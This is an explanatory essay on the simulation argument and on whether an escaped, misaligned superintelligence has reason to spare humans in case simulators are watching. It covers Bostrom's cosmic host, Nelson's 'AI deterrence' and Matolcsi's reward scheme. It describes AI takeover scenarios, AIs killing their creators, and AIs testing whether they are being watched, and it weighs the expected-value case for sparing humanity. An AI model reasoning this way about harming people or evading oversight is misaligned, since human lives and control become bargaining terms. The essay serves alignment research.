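# Would a New Superintelligence Have Reason to Think Simulators Are Watching How It Treats Humans?

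## The simulation argument and the idea of a cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the simulation argument in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). He concludes that either almost no civilisations come to run many detailed simulations of their own past, or people like us almost certainly live inside one. He later included the simulators, the civilisations or AIs that run such simulations, in his idea of a "cosmic host" of very powerful beings whose preferences might matter to any newcomer. A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in almost every kind of thinking, would be such a newcomer.

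Suppose an AI no longer depends on the humans who built it for power, and they have just lost the ability to switch it off. It wants only to make paperclips, and the humans have metal it could use. Before it acts, it considers that its world, humans included, might be a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation may be waiting to see what it does to the humans. Should that possibility change its decision?

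Researchers call an AI like this one misaligned because its goals conflict with what its creators want, and the paperclip maker is their standard example. Its creators are the humans who built it, whether real or simulated. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, thinks it plausible that considerations about simulation will affect a superintelligence's choices. He also suggests, though he calls the reasoning murky, that exceptional individuals may have an extra reason to suspect they are in a simulation, since simulators might take more interest in world-historical figures than in ordinary people. An AI about to take control of its planet would be a world-historical figure, so this reasoning would apply to it.

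### The 2003 argument

Bostrom starts by assuming substrate-independence, the view that conscious experience depends on the right computational structure, which silicon could carry as well as neurons do. He needs only a modest version, on which a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse. He doesn't need to assume that any program that behaves like a human is conscious. Anyone who rejects even the modest version can reject the argument at this point, because on their view simulated people have no experiences, so nobody who has experiences could be one.

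Bostrom estimates that a human brain performs $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. He puts the mental history of humankind, some 100 billion people living 50 years each, at $10^{33}$ to $10^{36}$ operations. (Multiplying his factors gives about ten times that, which makes no difference at this scale.) A computer with the mass of a large planet, built on design principles that engineers already understand, might perform $10^{42}$ operations per second, enough to simulate all of that history in a tiny fraction of a second.

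The surroundings take much less computing power to simulate than brains, since simulators need to fill in only what someone is looking at. Computers are an exception because people can check their output, so simulators may have to run each one down to its logic elements. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that our machines might eventually take more computing power to simulate than our brains. This possibility is serious for a world about to build a superintelligence, because simulating that world could soon become much more demanding.

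An ancestor simulation is a simulation of the history, or possible histories, from which the simulators came. Bostrom calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that physical law and its resources allow. To work out what share of people live in ancestor simulations, he uses four quantities:

- $f_P$ is the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to become posthuman.
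- $f_I$ is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that have both the interest and the means to run ancestor simulations.
- $N_I$ is the average number of ancestor simulations that such a civilisation runs.
- $H$ is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman.

Each simulation replays about $H$ lives. For every $H$ people outside simulations there are then, on average, $f_P f_I N_I H$ people inside them, and the simulated fraction of all human-like observers is

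$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P f_I N_I H}{f_P f_I N_I H + H} = \frac{f_P f_I N_I}{f_P f_I N_I + 1}$$

Suppose that one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, that one in a hundred of those runs ancestor simulations, and that each of these runs a million. Then there are 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 simulated people for every person outside a simulation, so 1,000 out of every 1,001 people, or 99.9%, live in simulations. With the other numbers fixed, the share of posthuman civilisations that run ancestor simulations would have to fall below one in 100,000 for most people to live outside them.

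A posthuman civilisation could run vastly more than a million simulations, so only a value of $f_P$ or $f_I$ very close to zero can keep the fraction down. Bostrom infers that at least one of these must be true:

1. Almost no human-level civilisations become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

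Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from the fraction of observers who are simulated to a person's credence that they are simulated themselves. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1; most people's credence that a fair coin will land heads is 0.5. Under the principle, if a fraction $x$ of all observers with human-type experiences are simulated, and a person has no information that bears on which group they belong to, their credence in being simulated should be $x$. Bostrom compares being simulated to carrying a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If 30% of people carry it, someone who has never been tested should have a credence of 0.3 that they carry it, however much they differ from the carriers in personality or experience.

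Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, points out that Bostrom's argument is not strictly an argument that we are simulated. It leaves three alternatives open, and in 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's credence roughly evenly among them. In 2025 he gave the third a "substantial probability" but declined to name a figure. Critics dispute several steps in the argument, including the one from fractions to credences.

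This argument also does not carry over directly to the AI with its paperclips. Bostrom's formula counts people with human-type experiences who live before their civilisation becomes posthuman. A new superintelligence does not have human-type experiences, and its arrival may end that era. It would need to estimate how many AIs in its position are simulated for each one that is not. Bostrom says it is less clear whether an indifference principle works across observers who are very different from one another.

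### The 2011 correction

The formula also had a mathematical flaw, which Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki reported eight years later in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011). The formula uses one average population, $H$, for every civilisation. In one example, only two civilisations ever exist. One dies out after a trillion people have lived in it. The other becomes posthuman after only a billion people and runs ten ancestor simulations. Half of all civilisations became posthuman and the average number of simulations is ten, so the formula puts the simulated share of all people at 5/6, or 83%. But there are ten billion simulated people and 1,001 billion real ones, so the actual share is about 1%.

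"A Patch for the Simulation Argument" proposes two repairs and presents either one as sufficient. One is to assume that civilisations that never run many simulations do not have astronomically larger populations before the posthuman stage than those that do. The paper's worked example allows a factor of a million. If simulating civilisations typically had 100 billion people in total before that stage, the others would need more than 100 million billion for the argument to fail. At a steady population of 20 billion, a species would have to go some 100 million years without dying out or developing posthuman technology.

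Alternatively, one can count only the people at a particular point in history. Their example is the person whose date of birth is the billionth closest to the making of the first one-megahertz processor. No history contains more than one such person, however large its population, so differences in population no longer matter. This way of counting also suits the AI's case, because its question is how many simulated and unsimulated minds exist at one particular turning point.

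Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, found further mistakes in both repairs. With the thresholds from the 2011 example, the conclusion follows only if "a significant number" of simulations means nearly a trillion. On Bostrom's estimates, one planet-sized computer could run that many in under a year, so the argument survives. But it is easier to believe that almost no civilisation runs a trillion ancestor simulations than that almost none runs a few thousand.

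### Base reality and the cosmic host

People in a simulation might build computers and run simulations of their own, so reality could have many levels. Base reality is the level that is not simulated. If nobody is simulating us, a programmer on Earth who simulates a village is in base reality and the villagers are not.

Near the end of the 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that if simulations can be nested and nobody can be sure of being in base reality, everybody has to consider that simulators may reward or punish them, perhaps by moral standards. Even a civilisation in base reality would have to consider this, because it could not tell that it was there. Everyone would then have a selfish reason to behave well, and Bostrom speculated that something like "a universal ethical imperative" might result. He did not think the consequences for human life were very radical. An AI that hesitates to harm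 its creators because it may be in a simulation is following the same reasoning, with far more at stake.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses the broader term "cosmic host" for the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence. The host could include simulators, galactic-scale civilisations, superintelligences and divine beings, and Bostrom argues that a new superintelligence would have reason to respect whatever norms they share. A host could exist even if our world is not a simulation, for instance if the universe is infinite and contains other advanced civilisations.

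Simulators stand out among these candidates because they have physical access to everything in the world they run, whereas a distant civilisation may never be able to reach Earth. Bostrom adds that simulators may still hold back if the purpose of the simulation requires them not to interfere.

### Values and trade at a distance

How much a possible reward matters to an AI depends on how its values scale with resources. An AI with linear values gains equally from each extra unit. For a paperclip maker with linear values, a hundred galaxies' worth of paperclips is a hundred times as good as one galaxy's worth. An AI with satiable values gains little from more resources once it has a certain amount. Bostrom thinks human values are quite satiable, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100. The linear paperclip maker would be indifferent between those two options,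 and would take the gamble if it offered 101 galaxies.

Some arguments about the host involve no contact. Acausal trade is cooperation between parties who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. For example, one civilisation might love forests and another music, with the two too far apart to exchange a signal. If each can predict that the other will help only if it helps in return, the forest lovers may fund orchestras while the music lovers plant trees. Bostrom describes members of the host coordinating in this way, by modelling one another's choices, though he does not use the term. The essay *what can we say about the cosmic host* distinguishes acausal trade from the related idea of cooperation between agents who reason alike. Such an agent cooperates because it expects similar agents to reach the same decision, without a negotiated exchange.

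### Three decision theories

Decision theory addresses whether it is rational to act on such predictions, and its usual test case is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has set out two boxes. The open box holds a thousand dollars. The closed box holds a million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The player must choose between these options after the contents have been fixed.

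Under causal decision theory, the player considers what the choice will cause. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes yields an extra thousand either way, so the player takes both. Under evidential decision theory, the player considers what each choice would be evidence of. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who leave the thousand can expect $990,000 on average and players who take both can expect $11,000, so the player leaves it. Under updateless decision theory, the player follows the policy that would have looked best before any evidence came in. That policy is also to leave the thousand, because the predictor puts the million in the box for players who have that policy.

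Evidential and updateless reasoners choose differently if the closed box has a glass lid. The predictor now puts in the million only if it expects the player to leave the thousand even after seeing the million. When the million is there, an evidential reasoner takes both boxes, because it can already see what the closed box contains. An updateless reasoner still leaves the thousand, because a policy of taking it would probably have meant an empty box.

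For the AI, the corresponding moment comes when it learns whether its world is a simulation. While it is unsure, even causal decision theory can give it a reason to spare its creators, because any simulators may reward it for doing so. That reason disappears once it is certain it is in base reality. An updateless AI might still spare the humans if that was the better policy before it knew whether it was in a simulation.

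### Three questions the AI has to answer

The AI's worry involves three questions that are easy to confuse: whether simulations of worlds like this one exist, how likely the AI is to be in one, and whether the simulators care what happens to the AI's creators.

Even if there are many simulations, the AI might have reason to think it is not in one. Bostrom suggests that simulating a posthuman civilisation might take too much computing power, in which case simulators might end each run just before its inhabitants reached that stage. There could then be billions of simulated humans and hardly any simulated superintelligences.

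Even if the AI were nearly certain that it was in a simulation, it still wouldn't know what the simulators want. The only motive in the formula is an interest in running simulations. Bostrom thinks that rewards based on familiar moral norms gain "a little bit of credibility" from the chance that the simulators descend from humans who recognised those norms, but this is a weak basis for a prediction. Suppose the AI gives a credence of 0.5 to being in a simulation, and a credence of 0.1 to its simulators rewarding kindness to creators if it is in one. Its credence in a reward for sparing the humans is then 0.05. Whether that is enough reason to spare them depends on the size of the reward, what the AI would give up by sparing them, and how likely it is that some simulators would reward the opposite.

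## Bostrom's case for respecting a cosmic host

An AI that suspects it has simulators still needs a reason to care what they want. Bostrom gives his fullest answer in a draft paper, "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host". He argues that a cosmic host probably exists, that it may care what happens even in places it does not control, and that its members may share cosmic norms, standards of conduct they expect newcomers to respect. Humans would then have reason to respect those norms and to build a superintelligence that does the same.

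Bostrom addresses this argument to humans deciding what kind of AI to build, not to a paperclip maker that has escaped their control. But he expects superintelligences to recognise the same reasons, and some of those reasons would apply to the paperclip maker too.

### Routes to a host

Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists because there are several ways it could. Its members could include simulators, gods, distant civilisations in an infinite universe, civilisations in the other universes that some theories in physics imply, and any superintelligences that humans later create.

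One of the physical theories, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, also affects the chance of being in a simulation. It holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Bostrom imagines a quantum coin toss that decides whether a simulator arises. Suppose the simulator would run 1,000 copies of a world like ours. If the toss has only one outcome, our credence in being simulated should be just under 50%, assuming we don't treat the larger number of observers in one outcome as evidence for that outcome. If both outcomes happen, there are 1,000 simulated worlds and two unsimulated ones, so our credence should be 99.8%. The expected amount of simulation is the same in both cases, so he doubts the difference matters to someone who cares only about the total.

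### Simulators who hold back

Bostrom compares simulators who choose not to intervene to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. The parents could legally inject the child with a serum that guarantees this. They might refrain because the injection would be overbearing or disrespect the child's autonomy, and still hope the child chooses the farm.

Simulators might likewise hope that an AI will spare its creators but choose not to ensure it. If they were running an experiment, they would also have a practical reason not to intervene, since steering the AI would keep them from learning what it would have done on its own.

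The AI therefore can't infer much from the fact that nobody has intervened. The restraint may also be temporary. Bostrom mentions religions in which God leaves people free during their lives and shapes their fate more directly afterwards. Simulators could similarly wait to respond until the AI had dealt with the humans.

Simulators might want the humans spared even if they don't care about humans. In Bostrom's example, one member of the host wants an individual to act in a certain way because a second member will predict that individual's behaviour and adjust its own. Similarly, simulators could want their AIs to treat creators well because another civilisation will cooperate more if it expects this.

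### How norms could form

A cosmic norm would need much wider agreement than the wishes of one group of simulators. Bostrom allows for hosts that range from many members working against one another to a single unified being. Members might come to share the same values as they develop, perhaps because societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves tend to become alike. They might also keep different values but agree on rules, as two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to stop them.

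Bostrom introduced the idea of a host in an earlier paper about the nature of morality, *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022). He lists simulation among the things that could help a host to coordinate. Civilisations that may be inside one another's simulations are unsure which level they are on, so each might favour rules that protect whoever turns out to be on the lower level.

The same paper uses a workplace analogy to explain why someone at the bottom of a hierarchy should pay attention to beings further up. A worker has to please the junior manager, who alone can affect the worker directly. But the junior manager answers to a senior manager, so it helps the worker to know what the senior manager wants. In a nested simulation, the AI would be the worker and its simulators the junior manager. The simulators might not care about humans but still reward kindness to them, because they worry about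 simulators of their own.

### Prudential and moral reasons

Bostrom separates prudential reasons for respecting cosmic norms from moral ones. A newcomer has a prudential reason to conform if doing so may affect what happens to it or to the things it wants. Simulators could give the paperclip maker such a reason by making its supply of paperclips depend on how it behaves.

He offers three kinds of moral reason:

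- Constitutive: cosmic norms, or an idealised version of them, may be part of what morality is. Truths about right and wrong would then depend partly on what those norms require.
- Derivative: even if morality has some other basis, it may tell us to defer. Someone who shares a sleeping compartment on a train may have a moral reason to leave the window open if all the other passengers want it open, even if nobody could stop them from closing it.
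- Epistemic: if moral truths do not depend on what anyone wants, the host's opinions are good evidence about them. Its members know far more than we do about almost everything else, and Bostrom sees no reason to think our species is an unusually good judge of morality.

Bostrom acknowledges that moral reasons may affect what a superintelligence does only if it has moral motivations. The paperclip maker has none, so it could understand all three arguments correctly and still not act on them. Only the prudential reasons could change its decision.

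Bostrom notes that some of those reasons may depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation would no longer have. The AI's doubt about whether it is in base reality could be one such uncertainty.

The norms might also cover motives. Bostrom suggests in the 2022 paper that someone who behaves well only out of fear of punishment is morally defective. In the later draft, he warns that how we arrive at a choice may be scrutinized as well as the choice itself, and adds that "Game theory may be morally suspect." Simulators could presumably read the AI's reasoning. If they held this view of motives, an AI that spared the humans only in the hope of a reward might not get one.

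### Why a host might want superintelligence

If Earth is beyond the host's reach, cosmic norms have little influence here. Humans barely know what the norms are, have little motivation to follow them, and are almost powerless beyond one planet. A superintelligence could work out the norms and act on them across a much larger region. Bostrom concludes that a host that cares about our region may want us to build one, if it expects that to be better than having none. A quarrelsome AI might be worse for the host than no AI at all. An AI that fully shared the host's preferences would be particularly safe, because it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would rather it did not exist.

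This argument fits a distant host better than it fits simulators, who can already reach everything in the world they run. But Bostrom points out in an appendix that the arrival date of superintelligence could affect how much computing power the simulators need. Suppose that a superintelligence takes more computing power to simulate than the human world before it, and that the simulators always stop in 2100. If the superintelligence arrives in 2060 instead of 2040, they have to simulate it for 40 years instead of 60, so the delay saves computing power. If they instead stop as soon as a superintelligence appears, the same delay takes more computing power, because they have to simulate another 20 years of human history. Bostrom tentatively treats such differences in computing power as a minor matter for the host.

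The simulators' rule for when to stop the run could matter a great deal to the AI. If the run ends when superintelligence appears, the AI has no time to harm its creators or to enjoy a reward inside the simulation. Simulators who want to see how it treats the humans have to keep the run going after it arrives, and that part may require the most computation.

Bostrom thinks a host would be more concerned about delays that could prevent superintelligence from ever being built. He considers a global moratorium more likely to have that effect than a voluntary six-month pause by a leading developer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to timing from the standpoint of people alive today. He sets aside simulations, aliens and trade between superintelligences as "arcane". He still calls these subjects relevant and important, but finds them harder to tackle and refers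 readers to the 2024 draft.

### What this would mean for the AI's creators

Neither the 2022 paper nor the 2024 draft names a cosmic norm against harming one's creators. The closest is Bostrom's guess in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* that we should not harm or disrespect local examples of things the host probably cares about. This would cover humans if the host cares about conscious beings, or if it includes simulators who descend from people like us and value their ancestors, but not if the host cares only about things like paperclips.

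Even a host that cares about all conscious beings might give an AI's creators no special standing, in which case the AI would owe them the same as it owed animals and other digital minds. The essay *what can we say about the cosmic host* proposes a small set of norms that very different civilisations might share. Two of them, giving some moral weight to every being that has moral status and preferring actions that can be undone, would count against exterminating humanity regardless of who built the AI.

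In the 2022 paper, Bostrom says we may want our AI to cherish its parents and look after us in our old age, and that "a little might go a long way". He presents this as a suggestion about what humans might aim for when they design an AI, separate from his guesses about what the host wants.

Bostrom argues that norms protecting the weak can arise even if powerful beings have the most say over them. One powerful faction may need wider support against another, for instance, or some powerful individuals may be kind. Such norms would matter to humans, who would be very weak next to a superintelligence. Bostrom would rescue a bumblebee that had strayed into his house, partly as a way of cooperating with "the great unknown", but he doesn't think this commits him to spending his life on bees. An AI with a similar attitude might leave humans the Earth and use the rest of the galaxy to make paperclips.

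Harm would be harder to judge in a simulation. Bostrom observes that simulators might be able to continue the lives of people who die in the simulation, and that they might not simulate everyone in enough detail to produce experiences. This could give the AI a reason to think that killing its creators would matter less. But simulators who wanted to know how the AI treats humans could hold the decision to kill against it even if they restored every victim.

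### Cooperative AIs and hungry ones

Bostrom thinks it plausible that a host would care less about a new AI's goals than about how cooperative it is. A host might not object, for example, to an AI that wants to make paperclips. Bostrom suggests that how cooperative an AI is depends partly on its decision theory and partly on how easily its goals can be satisfied.

An AI that wants only a million paperclips could make them in one factory and leave the stars to others, but one with linear values would compete with everybody for every star. Decision theory matters because members of the host may never meet, so an AI that ignores what distant parties predict about it would be a poor partner in agreements with them.

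Human values seem fairly satiable, so a host might prefer an AI that shares them to one with an insatiable goal. But Bostrom suggests that giving an AI a satiable goal could be technically easier than aligning it fully with what humans want. An AI that wants only a million paperclips might be perfectly acceptable to the host, but it is still misaligned and might take the metal it needs from humans.

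A host might even prefer a misaligned AI whose goal takes unlimited resources. Suppose that most members of the host are AIs that escaped their creators' control, and that failed alignment nearly always produces an AI that wants the universe to contain more paperclips. The existing members would welcome another such AI because they would all value every paperclip it made. Simulators of this kind may have gotten rid of their own creators, and might not object to an AI that did the same.

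This depends on the AIs wanting the same thing. If some want paperclips and others want staples, a newcomer that seeks resources is a rival to many of them, and Bostrom thinks the host may then prefer that humans solve alignment. Goals that refer to the AI itself cause a similar problem. If each member wants high reward for itself, members gain little from a newcomer that wants the same for itself.

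### Five assumptions

Bostrom's case depends on much more than the existence of powerful beings. According to *what can we say about the cosmic host*, it rests on a ladder of five assumptions, each of which depends on those before it:

1. Advanced civilisations are rational in some recognisable sense.
2. At least some of them can coordinate on a large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole.
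4. Some of these preferences are morally binding on us, or give us prudential reasons.
5. A superintelligence can discover what they are.

Even someone who finds each assumption likely should have limited confidence in the whole argument. If we give each assumption a credence of 0.8, given the ones before it, our credence that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If we give each 0.5, it is about 0.03.

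The essay tests the ladder mainly against what we might expect of aliens. It largely leaves out simulations and acknowledges that this omission matters. Several of its objections are much weaker when applied to simulators.

Coordination is the clearest example. Messages between stars take so long that distant civilisations would struggle to negotiate rules or check that others were keeping them. A simulator faces no such delay with the AI it is running and can reward that AI without anyone else's agreement. The AI could therefore have a prudential reason to please its simulator even if no cosmic norms existed.

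Such a reason would weaken the moral side of Bostrom's case. The essay defines a norm as a standard that several agents expect one another to keep, and classes a rule that a stronger party can impose with almost no effort as domination. A lone simulator's rules would usually be domination, so although the AI might obey them, it would be harder to argue that it ought to.

The doubts about rationality also apply differently to simulators. The essay cites the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, who argues that human-like intelligence is a quirk of our evolution and that we shouldn't expect to find it elsewhere. But simulators must at least be able to build computers and carry out long projects, so the AI can infer that they have some skill in pursuing their goals, though this isn't evidence that they are kind.

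Their preferences are harder to guess. The essay describes advanced civilisations that might not want to influence others, including some that would stay silent to preserve the diversity of life in the universe. Anyone who runs a simulation must want something from it, so simulators are unlikely to be completely indifferent. But they might want to study the AI's engineering, or the simulated weather, without caring what happens to the humans.

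The fifth assumption may be the most serious problem for an AI that would like to comply. The essay expresses doubt that reasoning alone could establish whether a host exists, and suggests that we might need evidence from the search for extraterrestrial life. Its author has begun to test how language models respond to the idea of a host, but their answers are not evidence about what a host wants. A simulated AI would be in a worse position than an astronomer, because its simulators would control everything it could observe. If the simulation's purpose requires them not to interfere, they may also have to keep their wishes secret. One proposed remedy is for humans to say in advance what they would reward if they ever became the simulators.

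## The proposal to reward simulated AIs that spare their creators

Humans could promise that, if they ever build a superintelligence that shares their values, they will use a little of their wealth to simulate worlds in which an AI takes over, and reward the AIs that spare the humans. This promise would make the simulators' wishes easier to guess. A misaligned AI in a world where humans failed to build such a superintelligence would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. The proposal requires only that some successful civilisations be willing to pay for the simulations, and doesn't depend on a cosmic host or on shared norms.

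### Nelson's promise

The earliest version that later writers cite is by Rolf Nelson, who posted it in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about the future of AI. Nelson imagined two futures. In one, humans build a friendly AI in 2040. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places, and it is about to kill everyone by turning the Earth into computers for the task.

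Nelson promised that in the friendly future, around 2050, he would ask the friendly AI to recreate the rogue one with the same goals, beliefs and observations. The copy would run up to the moment of its decision. If it tried to destroy humanity, he would switch it off before it finished its calculation. If it rewrote itself to be friendly and found a harmless way to calculate, he would let it finish.

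The promise is meant to influence the original rogue AI, which will know about it from reading the internet. That AI can't tell whether it is the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050, so it may decide not to risk being switched off. Nelson called this "AI deterrence".

His choice of goal makes the AI easier to reward. A calculation is just as complete if it happens inside a simulation, so the simulators can satisfy this AI by leaving it running. A paperclip maker might not count simulated paperclips, in which case its simulators would have to reward it outside the simulation.

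Nelson suspected that a friendly AI could design a better promise than he could, so in November 2007 he made an "Open Promise" to carry out whichever promise a friendly AI later judged would have been best to make. The chosen promise could use about one part in 100,000 of the resources people had by then, and it could not require anything they considered blatantly unethical. It also had to improve humanity's prospects by at least the same factor, such as by lowering the chance of destruction from 50% to below 49.9995%. A rogue AI would have to work out the terms by predicting what a friendly AI would choose.

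Turchin (2021) points out in *Message to Any Future AI* that Nelson's plan has a weakness, because the rogue AI may doubt that Nelson would ever have a friendly AI to ask, or that a friendly AI could model it accurately.

Nelson later noticed that the philosopher Adam Elga had made a similar argument about humans in 2004. In Elga's thought experiment, Dr Evil learns that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender, since he can't tell which of the two he is, but was not entirely comfortable with this conclusion. Nelson guessed that Elga would not actually surrender in Dr Evil's position. This matters for AI deterrence because a mind might understand the argument and still not act on it. Nelson remarked in 2012 that humans never change their behaviour because of simulation arguments, and that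 whatever explains this might apply to other minds too.

### Anthropic capture

Bostrom called the general idea "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI is anthropically captured if it thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists anthropic capture among several ways to control an AI without changing its goals. Others include boxing, or cutting the AI off from the outside world as far as possible, and tripwires, which are hidden limits that trigger a shutdown if the AI crosses them.

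Boxes and tripwires fail once an AI has escaped and nobody can switch it off. Anthropic capture might still work then, because it relies on the AI's own doubt about whether it is in a simulation.

### Matolcsi's scheme

In 2024 David Matolcsi turned this idea into a detailed proposal. He was replying to the AI researcher Nate Soares, who sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans.

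Matolcsi's simulators are a civilisation that has solved alignment and spread across a large part of the universe. They use a small share of their resources to run many simulations of societies about to build human-level AI. The simulations need to fool only young AIs, which are clever enough to take over their world but have not had time to build far more intelligent successors. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the civilisation could set aside physical planets, let life evolve there under a fake sky, and monitor everything with tiny robots, though Matolcsi doubts this will be necessary.

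The simulators wait until a misaligned AI has taken over the simulated world, then watch what it does. To earn the reward, the AI must first stabilise the situation and prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, without otherwise harming the humans. It must then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them. This commitment must let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, with the AI intervening only as much as necessary to stop them from wiping themselves out with new technology.

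The AI has to bind itself in this way before it becomes clever or well informed enough to find out whether its world is a simulation. If it could promise to be kind, investigate, and then decide, an AI in base reality might conclude that nobody was watching and kill the humans after all. The simulators would then have rewarded good behaviour in their simulations without protecting anyone outside them. *Alignment by default*, another post from 2024, similarly argues that simulators could not safely release an AI that would behave differently once it found evidence that its world was real, because it would find such evidence outside.

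Matolcsi therefore treats early investigation as a refusal. Until it has bound itself, the AI may not build much smarter successors, colonise space on a large scale, or run enormous computations to strain the simulators' hardware. Afterwards it can conquer the rest of the universe. It will probably become more confident that it is in base reality as its territory grows, since few simulators would bother to simulate so much, but by then it can no longer harm the humans. The scheme also works without an unusual decision theory, because the AI chooses while it is still uncertain whether it is in a simulation.

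The AI might find it difficult to bind itself, because it would have to make sure all its successors kept the commitment, which is an alignment problem of its own. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needed. He expects a sensible AI to want to solve this problem anyway before it builds anything smarter than itself.

Once the AI has made its commitment, the simulators ask their own superintelligence whether the AI will keep it. If so, they reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets outside the simulation, to use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture sentient beings. If the AI harms the humans or tests too early whether its world is a simulation, the simulators stop it. They might keep it running on a server for ethical reasons, but it can't expect more than that.

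Matolcsi also describes what he would pay for conduct that falls short of the ideal or goes beyond it:

| What the AI does | What Matolcsi would pay |
|---|---|
| Leaves humanity alive and free on Earth | 10 planets, minus a deduction in proportion to the number of people it killed while taking over |
| Also improves the Earth in ways that he approves of and its inhabitants don't really oppose | 10 more planets |
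| Permanently leaves only some humans alive and free | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone physically but runs copies of their minds in a virtual world | 2 planets, if the copies have experiences like those of the originals |

These are one person's terms, and a simulated AI would probably be dealing with someone else. Matolcsi thinks the AI could still make a reasonable guess at what such simulators want. Its training would have required it to predict what humans would approve of, and guessing what simulators want is a harder problem of the same kind.

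Matolcsi hoped for a better bargain with an AI that wants only to survive or finish a limited task, since such an AI has little use for extra planets. The simulators would ask it to build a successor aligned with humanity and hand over power. If it did, they would guarantee its survival or the completion of its task. If it only bound itself not to harm humans, it would have a 50% chance of surviving, and if it refused to cooperate at all, at most 25%. Matolcsi keeps that last figure above zero so that the AI is always better off for having been created, both for moral reasons and to avoid making a threat, which some AIs might ignore on principle. He later conceded that this more ambitious bargain would probably fail, because other simulators could make rival offers to the same AI.

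This offer could also encourage AIs to seize power, because an AI that seized power and then gave it back would be rewarded, while one that let its developers train it into alignment would lose its original goals and get nothing. Matolcsi therefore proposes saving a copy of the second AI from before its values changed, reviving it outside the simulation, and rewarding it at least as well as the first.

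### What the simulators owe

The tests involve creating whole worlds of minds and letting an AI take them over. Matolcsi proposes that every being the simulators create should eventually be glad to exist. He would prefer the simulated humans and animals to have no experiences, or to be played by willing actors from outside the simulation. If the AI could detect either arrangement, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make up for their suffering.

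The simulators can't avoid the problem this way for the AI. If they never created conscious AIs in simulations, a conscious AI in base reality could infer that it was not simulated, and the scheme would not restrain it. So the simulators have to create AIs that may be conscious, and they owe those AIs decent treatment even if the AIs refuse the deal.

Matolcsi admits that, under his rule, an AI whose existence was constant misery might reason that considerate simulators would never have created it. It would then conclude that it was in base reality, or at least not in one of his tests, and would feel free to kill everyone. He accepts this risk because he considers the rule more important.

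### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 civilisations reach the point of building a superintelligence and 100 of them solve alignment, so the success rate $p$ is 0.1. Each of the 100 runs $N$ = 1,000 simulated takeovers, which makes 100,000 in all. The other 900 civilisations each suffer a real takeover. An AI that has just taken over its world, and considers itself equally likely to be any of these, should have the following credence that it is simulated:

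$$\frac{pN}{pN + 1 - p} = \frac{100}{100.9} \approx 0.991$$

Suppose also that sparing the Earth costs the AI one planet if its world is real and earns it ten if its world is simulated. Its expected gain from sparing the Earth is

$$0.991 \times 10 - 0.009 \times 1 \approx 9.9 \text{ planets.}$$

At these prices, a paperclip maker with linear values should spare the Earth if its credence in being simulated is above 1/11, or about 9%. Successful civilisations can compensate for a low success rate by running more simulations. If only one civilisation in a million solved alignment, each would have to run about 100,000 simulated takeovers for the AI to break even. (Whether they could afford the payments is a separate question.)

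Not everyone accepts this way of counting. In the example, $p$ is the share of many actual civilisations that succeed. If 0.1 is instead the chance that a single civilisation succeeds, the AI's credence may be only 0.1, for the same reason as in Bostrom's quantum coin toss, and its expected gain would be a tenth of a planet. Matolcsi himself is unsure whether simple counting is valid in an infinite universe. The example also assumes that every simulator is running this kind of test and will give the promised reward.

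*Alignment by default* needs a much smaller credence that the AI is being tested, because it assumes that more is at stake. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated that an AI capturing all the sun's energy would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of it by letting sunlight reach the Earth. If the AI would lose everything by failing a test, the post argues, it should leave us the sunlight even if its credence that it is being tested is only slightly above that fraction. A commenter objected that simulators might equally be testing for something that requires killing the humans, such as efficient use of the Earth's matter. Tiny probabilities of such tests could cancel out the reason to spare humans.

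### How its supporters think it could fail

In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Nelson listed the weak points of his plan and judged its chance of success to be small but not negligible, which he thought was enough to make it worth trying. He expanded the list in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), and Matolcsi's own list includes many of the same points.

The simulators may never run the tests. They might lose interest once they are safe, adopt ethical rules against creating minds for this purpose, or decide that the simulated AI is too likely to escape. Nelson also worried about a "credibility gap", because people who promise a reward now may not want to give it later, or may do as little as a vague promise allows. Readers raised the same objection to Matolcsi's proposal. He still hopes to keep his word, but he came to agree that nobody should promise specific actions before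 they understand how such deals could expose them to blackmail.

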